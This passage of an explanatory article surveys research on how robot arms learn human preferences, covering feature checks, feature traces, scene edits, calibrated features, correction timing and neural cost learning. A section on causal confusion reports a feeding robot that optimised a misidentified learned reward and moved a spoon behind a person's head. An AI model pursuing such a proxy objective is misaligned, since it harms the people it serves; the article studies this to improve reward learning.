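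An October follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), replaced the extra demonstrations with choices between two motions. The robot keeps its estimates for well-demonstrated features, discards those for neglected features, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the question that should reduce its uncertainty most, which tends to be about a neglected feature. In simulation, it scored 13% higher on average after five questions than a standard method that kept all the original estimates.

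In a study with 12 people, discarding the bad estimates and naming the neglected feature each improved the learned objective (p < 0.001 for both). Naming the feature also reduced participants' reported effort. But the researchers again told the robot which features were neglected. In simulation, a robot that misdiagnosed a feature discarded a good estimate and did worse until answers to its questions replaced it. Naming a feature could also lower the score when only one was neglected. The score peaked after a few questions and then fell, because the simulated people judged that feature alone and revealed nothing about how to balance it against the others.

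Both studies assume that the needed features are already on the robot's list. If the woman swerved to avoid a cat and the list has no feature for cats, her distance from the laptop may vary widely as a side effect, and the robot would then ask about the laptop. Low variance can also mislead, because a laptop that stays in another room gives the same value on every path, as if the woman were controlling her distance from it perfectly.

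The answers can help distinguish a neglected feature from a missing one. If the woman now keeps a steady distance from the laptop and some weighting of the features fits her paths, the original demonstrations probably gave too little information about that distance. If no weighting fits her new paths either, the designer should look for a feature that isn't on the list.

### A perfect fit with the wrong features

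A test can also pass when it should fail, which Bobu and colleagues call perhaps the biggest limitation of their method. The problem gets worse as the hypothesis space grows.

A simple case shows how fast a test loses power. Suppose a person answers n questions, each a choice between two paths, for reasons that have nothing to do with the robot's k features. Her answers might as well be coin tosses. If the weights can be negative and the questions are sufficiently varied, the probability that some weighting reproduces every answer is

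2 × [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + ... + C(n−1, k−1)] / 2ⁿ

where C(n−1, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n−1. This is a standard result in geometry.

| Features | 10 answers | 20 answers | 40 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9% | 0.04% | Almost 0% |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 0.05% |
| 20 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

With ten features and ten answers, a perfect fit is certain, so it isn't evidence that the features are good. The designer needs to ask many more distinct questions than there are features, and more still if the robot allows for mistakes.

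The results in the table are better than we should expect with real people, because people's reasons often overlap with the robot's features. For example, some participants who kept a cup away from their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop.

### Combining the checks

A designer can learn more by combining these checks, because the explanations predict different results. Suppose the woman makes the same trip five times, and the cup passes 28, 30, 32, 29 and 31 cm to the left of a straight line. The best-fitting weights predict 20 cm, but her average is 30 cm, with a standard error of about 0.7 cm, so random wobble can't explain the gap. A cat that comes and goes is also an unlikely explanation, since her paths hardly vary. A steady drift of the arm could still explain the gap, and the designer can test for that with the taped line.

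The designer should then move the objects independently. If closeness to the laptop is always twice closeness to her body, a weight of 1 on the laptop alone gives each path the same cost as a weight of 2 on her body alone. Moving the laptop while she stays in her chair changes that ratio, as in the earlier example where an arm had learned to avoid the wrong thing.

The designer should keep some of these layouts out of the training data entirely. If the designer instead holds out one trip from each layout, the robot will have trained on every layout in the test, and a laptop weight that stands in for her body may pass the test. Predicting her path in a new layout is a harder test, though it can expose a missing feature only if that feature matters in that layout.

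In the Franka study, people's demonstrations varied more on the other features after the robot had named one. A robot that asks people about their intent should therefore start with an open question, such as "What were you trying to avoid?", and name a feature from its own list only afterwards.

| Step | What it can reveal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Give the person a task with a known objective | A wrong model of the person | Researchers have used such tasks to model people; using them to rule out missing features is an inference |
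| Repeat the same trip | Noise, or information that the data omit | Benac and colleagues tested a related idea on simulated and hospital data; its use with household robots is an inference |
| Move objects independently | Features that stand in for one another | Inference, though Bobu and colleagues found that a new starting position changed β |
| Hold out whole layouts | Features that work only in familiar rooms | Inference for robot arms; the driving studies held out drives or answers, mostly from familiar situations |
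| Show the robot's preferred path | A wrong choice set | Inference |
| Ask an open question about intent | A missing feature or missing information | Inference |
| Name a feature and ask about it | An underspecified feature | Tested in two studies of 12 people, always with the right feature named |

The full set of checks requires a lot of work from the person. Five trips in each of four layouts is 20 demonstrations, but a household robot may get only five. An open question takes a few seconds, so it is a sensible place to start. If the person mentions the cat, the designer can use the remaining demonstrations for trips with and without it.

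## How can missing features be added, and do learned features end the problem?

After the woman explains that she swerved to avoid a cat, the robot still needs a number that rises as the cup gets closer to the cat. Most homes don't have an engineer who could write a formula for it. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2021) propose that the person teach the robot this number by moving its arm. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) extend the method to robots that start with no features.

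### Teaching a feature by moving the arm

The method begins when a person pushes the robot to correct it. The robot estimates β from the push, and if β is below the researchers' threshold of 0.1, it pauses and asks her to teach it a feature. She does this with feature traces, which are movements from where the feature is strong to where it is weak. To teach closeness to a laptop, she holds the cup above the middle of the laptop and moves it outwards until she is comfortable with the distance. She repeats this in different directions and from different heights. Her traces can include places that no good path would visit, because she isn't demonstrating the task.

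A trace gives the robot an order, not measurements. The feature should be at least as high at each position as at any later one. A trace with 31 recorded positions, the average in one of the experiments, contains 31 × 30 / 2 = 465 ordered pairs, so ten such traces contain 4,650. The researchers train a small neural network φ to predict the order of each pair, using

P(s ranks above s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′)))

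If the network gives the earlier position a value of 2 and the later one a value of 1, it assigns a 73% probability to the right order, and training pushes the two values further apart.

If the network learned only the order within each trace, its values could fall from 9 to 8 along one trace and from 3 to 2 along another, even if both start directly above the laptop. The researchers therefore also train it to give all the starting points one value and all the end points another. If a trace can't start where the feature is strongest, the person can tell the robot what percentage of full strength it starts at.

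The robot then adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero and returns to the push it couldn't explain. In the earlier example, a person levelled a tilted cup, and the robot wrongly raised its table weight because her twist also lowered the table feature by 0.5. Suppose she has now taught it a tilt feature, which the twist lowered by 0.8. Tilt changed the most, so with a step size of 1 the robot raises the tilt weight to 0.8 and leaves the table weight unchanged. Its next plan keeps the cup more level.

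Traces don't fully determine a feature's shape. One function might fall steeply near the laptop and another gradually, and both could fit the same order. The weight can't correct a wrong shape, because it only scales the whole function up or down. A taught feature can therefore have the wrong shape, just as the driving simulator's hand-written heading feature did.

### How well do taught features work?

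An expert who knew the algorithm taught six features on a real arm with seven joints. The researchers compared each learned feature with the formula the expert had in mind, at 10,000 random positions. Four traces were enough to learn distance to the table and closeness to a laptop. The hardest feature penalised passing over two objects and, less heavily, passing between them. The network learned the general shape of this feature but missed the detail.

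The network recovered the detail when the researchers cut its inputs from 27 numbers to 9, keeping only the positions of the robot's hand and the two objects. The longer list also included the position of every joint, and joint positions tend to change together, so the network could learn to rely on the wrong ones. For the same reason, the researchers gave the network either positions or orientations, but not both. They tried a procedure that chose between the two automatically, and it was right about 85% of the time. The person no longer has to write a formula, but someone still has to choose the network's inputs.

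Bobu and colleagues then compared taught features with a network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot had one relevant and one irrelevant feature but lacked another relevant one. The network received the two known features as well as the 27 raw positions. With taught features, the robot learned a more accurate reward at every amount of data tested (F(1,595) = 335.5, p < 0.0001) and produced better paths (F(1,596) = 15.0, p = 0.0001). By the same calculation as for the β study, the choice of method explains about 36% of the remaining variation in the reward's error but only about 2% of the variation in the quality of the paths. Many of the network's errors were probably in places where a good path wouldn't go.

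The advantage also depends on the task. When experts taught every feature from scratch, the network produced equally good paths in the task where only distance to the table mattered. The difference in paths was significant only when the researchers excluded that task and analyzed the tasks with two or three features (p = 0.0097).

Twelve people with technical backgrounds then tried teaching features themselves. Because of the pandemic, they dragged a simulated arm with a mouse instead of holding a real one. Each person gave ten traces for each of three features. Their features were far better than untrained networks (p < 0.0001) and not significantly worse than the experts' (p = 0.0964), though 12 people may be too few to detect a real difference.

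When the robot lacked only one feature, a feature taught by these beginners still led to a more accurate reward than the raw-state network did (p < 0.0001), even though the network learned from expert demonstrations on a real arm. When beginners had taught all the features, the advantage disappeared. The researchers suspect that using a mouse was part of the cause, since it is hard to judge distances in three dimensions on a flat screen. But errors in several features can also add up, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

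The researchers told people which features to teach. At home, a person would have to work out what bothered her and then find a movement that expresses it, which is easy when the concern is a laptop but hard when it is something like comfort. Some preferences may not divide into features at all. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* (2024) gives the example of someone who prefers a football to a basketball but doesn't otherwise care about a ball's bounciness, colour or size.

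False alarms also create more work for the person. In the earlier example, a robot asked 27 questions for every 100 pushes, and 18 of them were unnecessary. If each question became a request for ten traces, the person would give 180 unnecessary traces, unless she could tell the robot that it already had the feature it needed.

Bobu and colleagues suggest the robot could use its confidence estimate to decide whether to keep a new feature. The push that prompted the lesson would be a poor test because the person designed the feature to explain it, so a later push in a different part of the room would be better.

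### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

A push on the robot's arm and a feature trace both change many things at once. In *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026) propose keeping the robot's motion fixed while the person rearranges the scene until that motion is acceptable. The person moves virtual objects around a virtual robot in extended reality, so nothing gets broken.

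Suppose a laptop and a vase are side by side, and the arm passes over both. The person could push the arm away, or she could replay the same motion and slide the laptop out from under it:

| What she does | Change in path length | Change in closeness to laptop | Change in closeness to vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes the arm aside | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| Slides the laptop away | 0 | −3 | 0 |

The push could be meant to protect the laptop, the vase or both. The edit leaves the arm's speed, posture and path length unchanged, and the vase hasn't moved, so protecting the laptop is the only remaining explanation. A person can also use an edit to express a preference that they can't express with a push, such as wanting a cup on the table to be farther from the laptop, because moving the arm doesn't change the distance between the cup and the laptop.

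An edit to the scene identifies an object more reliably than it identifies the person's reason for moving it. Sliding the laptop away from the arm may also move it away from a window or closer to the edge of the table. The person might also have been worried about her own body but moved the laptop because it was easier to move than her chair.

To use edits, a robot needs a model that treats moving an object much like moving the arm. The researchers' "relational" model uses the same network to score each object separately, and the highest scores mostly determine the feature's value. Its inputs are the object's position relative to the robot's hand, its type, and attributes such as whether it is open, fragile or hot. If the laptop moves 10 cm to the left, its relative position changes exactly as if the hand had moved 10 cm to the right. The researchers also tried two graph models, which learn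 relations between objects, and the original method of Bobu's team.

In the simplest test, the robot had to learn not to pass over a laptop. All the models learned this from movements of the arm, but only the relational model learned a similar feature from edits. The graph models marked too wide an area as dangerous, and the original method recognised only small areas directly above the laptop.

The second test put a harmless cup beside the laptop and later checked the robot with the laptop somewhere else. After learning from arm movements, every model still avoided the laptop and cup's old location. After learning from edits, the relational model came close to the correct feature, the graph models again marked too wide an area, and the original method failed to connect the feature with the laptop. The edits supplied information that the arm movements lacked, which supports the main idea,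 but the information was useful only to a suitable model.

Ngui and colleagues generated all the traces themselves and leave a user study for future work. They also specified the object types and attributes by hand. If a person wants the robot to be careful with borrowed things, but no attribute records who owns what, the robot can't learn that she moved a vase because it was borrowed, no matter how many times she moves it.

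### Features that matter only sometimes

In a third test, Ngui's team wanted the robot to avoid the laptop when carrying an open cup, but not a closed one. They taught this with arm movements and added closed-cup traces, along which the feature should stay constant. The original method did not receive information about whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both. The graph models had almost no error with the closed cup.

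A weighted sum can't express this kind of preference even if the robot has a feature for each part of it. Suppose c is closeness to a stove and h is the stove's heat, both from 0 to 1. With the cost

a·c + b·h

moving closer by 0.5 adds 0.5a, whether the stove is hot or cold. A person who cares about the distance only when the stove is hot needs a feature like c × h, which adds 0.5 when h = 1 and nothing when h = 0.

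*Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) describes a way to learn such combinations. A network takes one existing feature and the full state of the scene, and returns an adjusted value called a calibrated feature. To train it, the robot shows a person two scenes and asks which is better on that feature alone, such as distance to the stove. If she answers that they are equal whenever the stove is off, the network learns to ignore the distance in those scenes. The robot then learns ordinary weights on the calibrated features by asking which of two scenes she prefers overall.

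This separates the effect of the situation on a feature from the person's priorities. For example, a hot stove changes how much distance matters, but it needn't change how much someone values safety over speed. The robot can therefore reuse a calibrated feature when it meets a person with different priorities or starts a new task.

The researchers tested the method on simulated tasks in which an arm carried a block, a cup or a sharp utensil, and compared it with networks that learn a shared set of features from many tasks. Calibrated features needed about a tenth as many questions about overall preferences to reach the same accuracy. With only 5 to 10 of those questions, calibrated features were up to 15% more accurate. These question counts leave out the earlier questions about single features. In the experiment where context affected one feature, each method first received 100 training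 questions.

In a user study, 12 people were able to teach the robot their own contextual preferences, which differed from person to person. This is more realistic than asking everyone to teach the same formula. But the method still starts from a list of features. The simulated robot was also given the stove's heat, the block's weight, the cup's fullness or the utensil's sharpness, so it had to learn which inputs mattered but did not have to discover that one was missing.

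### Learning from the moments before a correction

Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences*, drop the weighted sum in a different way. People correct a robot when its behaviour becomes bad enough, so the moments before a correction also carry information. The researchers turn each correction into comparisons. The corrected path should be better than the robot's planned path, and the robot's behaviour should get steadily worse until the person intervenes. An alternative version lets the behaviour improve before it gets worse.

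The data came from 120 people who supervised a real arm as it picked up objects and put them down, and who corrected it 876 times. The researchers trained both weighted sums and neural networks on the same seven features, then tested how well each could infer the arm's intended goal. These are the average errors, measured as KL divergence, so lower is better:

| Comparisons used in training | Weighted sum | Neural network |
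|---|---|---|
| Whole corrected path against whole planned path | 1.70 | 0.70 |
| Corrected against planned path, at 30 matched points | 1.57 | 0.07 |
| Each moment before the correction against the next | 2.10 | 0.16 |

Both columns use the same features, so the weighted sum was a real restriction. But training also rewarded the models for inferring the correct goal, which makes a flexible model's success less surprising. That success doesn't show that the network's values match what people felt about the motion.

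The researchers also trained models to forecast when a person would intervene. The best model was off by about a second on average. For the final test, they held out all the corrections from some people, which is a stronger test than holding out a few corrections from people in the training data. A model that combined comparisons from before and after the correction did about as well on these new people, both at inferring goals and at forecasting.

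The method still assumes that its seven features can represent what a person wants. These features describe the arm's motion, including how directly it heads for its goal, how consistent its velocity is and how clearly it signals where it is going. None of them describes a cat, a laptop or the person's face. A person who intervenes because the arm comes too close to her would contribute misleading comparisons about the seven features. Wang and Fitzgerald haven't yet used the learned values to control a robot, so the study doesn't show whether those values would reduce the need for corrections.

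### Learning the whole objective from raw states

Researchers have long tried to do without a feature list. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) trained neural networks to represent a robot's cost function. The robot attempts the task, and the network learns to give the human demonstrations a lower cost than the robot's attempts. The robot then improves its attempts under the new cost function, and the process repeats. As the attempts improve, the network has to find subtler differences between them and the demonstrations.

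People guided a real robot's arm through 25 to 30 demonstrations of each of two tasks. One was to put a plate gently into a dish rack. The researchers had tried writing a cost for this by hand, and the robot cracked a plate. With the learned cost it succeeded every time. The other task was to pour almonds from one cup into another, with these results:

| What the robot used for pouring | Success rate |
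|---|---|
| Behaviour learned together with a neural-network cost | 84.7% |
| New behaviour, learned from the finished neural-network cost | 34% |
| Behaviour learned together with a quadratic cost | 0% |

The bottom row is the best argument for networks. The quadratic cost is a weighted sum of squares and products, much like the formula for the drone pilot, and the robot couldn't learn to pour with it. A better set of hand-written features might have worked, but someone would have had to find it. A large enough network can approximate any continuous function of its inputs, including a sharp peak in heading, an ideal distance or a product such as closeness times heat, so the designer no longer has to anticipate the right formula.

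The drop from 84.7% to 34% is the best argument against treating the learned cost as a statement of what people want. Finn and colleagues found that for complex skills, the cost tended to explain the demonstrations only locally. It helped while the robot was learning the cost and the behaviour together, but was much less reliable for learning the task afresh. They recommend keeping the behaviour and discarding the cost in such cases, but a household robot needs the cost to replan whenever someone moves the laptop.

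The method also required choices about inputs. For the plate, the network received the gripper's position and speed relative to the target. For the almonds, it also received visual features that another network had extracted from camera images. The researchers tried learning a cost directly from pixels, but too many different costs fitted the demonstrations. They also trained the network to make the cost fall steadily along each demonstration, which closely resembles the assumption behind feature traces.

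### A reward can predict choices and still teach the wrong behaviour

Scarce data is only part of the difficulty. Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, gave neural networks more than 52,000 comparisons between simulated motions. The comparisons followed a known reward, and the inputs included everything needed to express it. The networks predicted new comparisons very accurately. The researchers then trained one robot on each learned reward and another on the true reward:

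| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In most of the feeding robot's training motions, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. If the spoon moves from 20 cm in front to 10 cm and then to 0, both its distance to the mouth and its position along that line fall. The network learned to reward a lower position instead of a shorter distance. When the robot optimised this reward, it moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head, because a position of −10 cm is lower than 0.

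This mistake, called causal confusion, occurs when the network relies on something correlated with what matters instead of on what matters itself. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) cites a similar case from a video game, where the coin was always on the right and agents learned to run right instead of getting the coin. The problem isn't unique to neural networks, since the moved laptop caused the same kind of error in a weighted sum of only two features, but neural networks can use many more coincidences.

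The new comparisons couldn't reveal the error because they came from the same kinds of motion as the training data, while optimisation led the robot to different kinds of motion. The learned reward gave the feeding robot's bad behaviour a score of 277 and the best behaviour under the true reward only 124, so the robot was successfully optimising its learned reward.

Tien and colleagues found that removing irrelevant inputs helped a great deal. For the reaching task, the true reward depended only on the distance to the target and the effort used, but the network also received joint angles and speeds. The more of these extra inputs the researchers left in, the worse the robot did. This seems to contradict Milli and colleagues' finding that extra features are much safer than missing ones, but differences between the settings may explain why. The robots in Milli's study learned weights from a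 person's orders and chose among ten actions, while those in Tien's study used flexible networks and could search for unusual motions that scored well.

So a designer can't give the network every available measurement and expect it to ignore the irrelevant ones. More varied examples help, and Tien and colleagues also point to methods that keep collecting feedback during learning. If the feeding robot showed its planned motion in simulation before trying it, a person would reject it at once, and that rejection would give the network information missing from the 52,000 earlier comparisons.

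### What a network can't see

Varied examples don't help if the inputs omit what matters. A network can't learn about a cat that its inputs don't record, however large the network is, and it may fit some other pattern that hides the omission.

Designers could use language models to add to the list of inputs and features. Asked what might matter when a robot carries coffee through a kitchen, a language model may well list pets, children and hot stoves. Forsey-Smerek and colleagues mention language models as one possible source of their method's starting features. The method takes those features as given, so its results don't show whether a language model's suggestions would cover what people want.

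A language model's suggestion must be measurable before it can be used as a feature. For example, "distance from the cat" requires a camera that can find the cat and a way to compute the distance. And as the list of suggestions grows, a perfect fit to the data becomes weaker evidence that the features are right. The designer could use the language model to propose candidates, then use feature traces or environment edits to find out which ones this person cares about.

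Vision-language models, which relate images to text, could remove the need for some formulas by scoring how well a camera image fits a description such as "the cup is far from the cat". They would still depend on what the image shows. An electric hob can look the same hot or cold, so a robot with only a camera can't learn to avoid the hot one, however many photographs it trains on.
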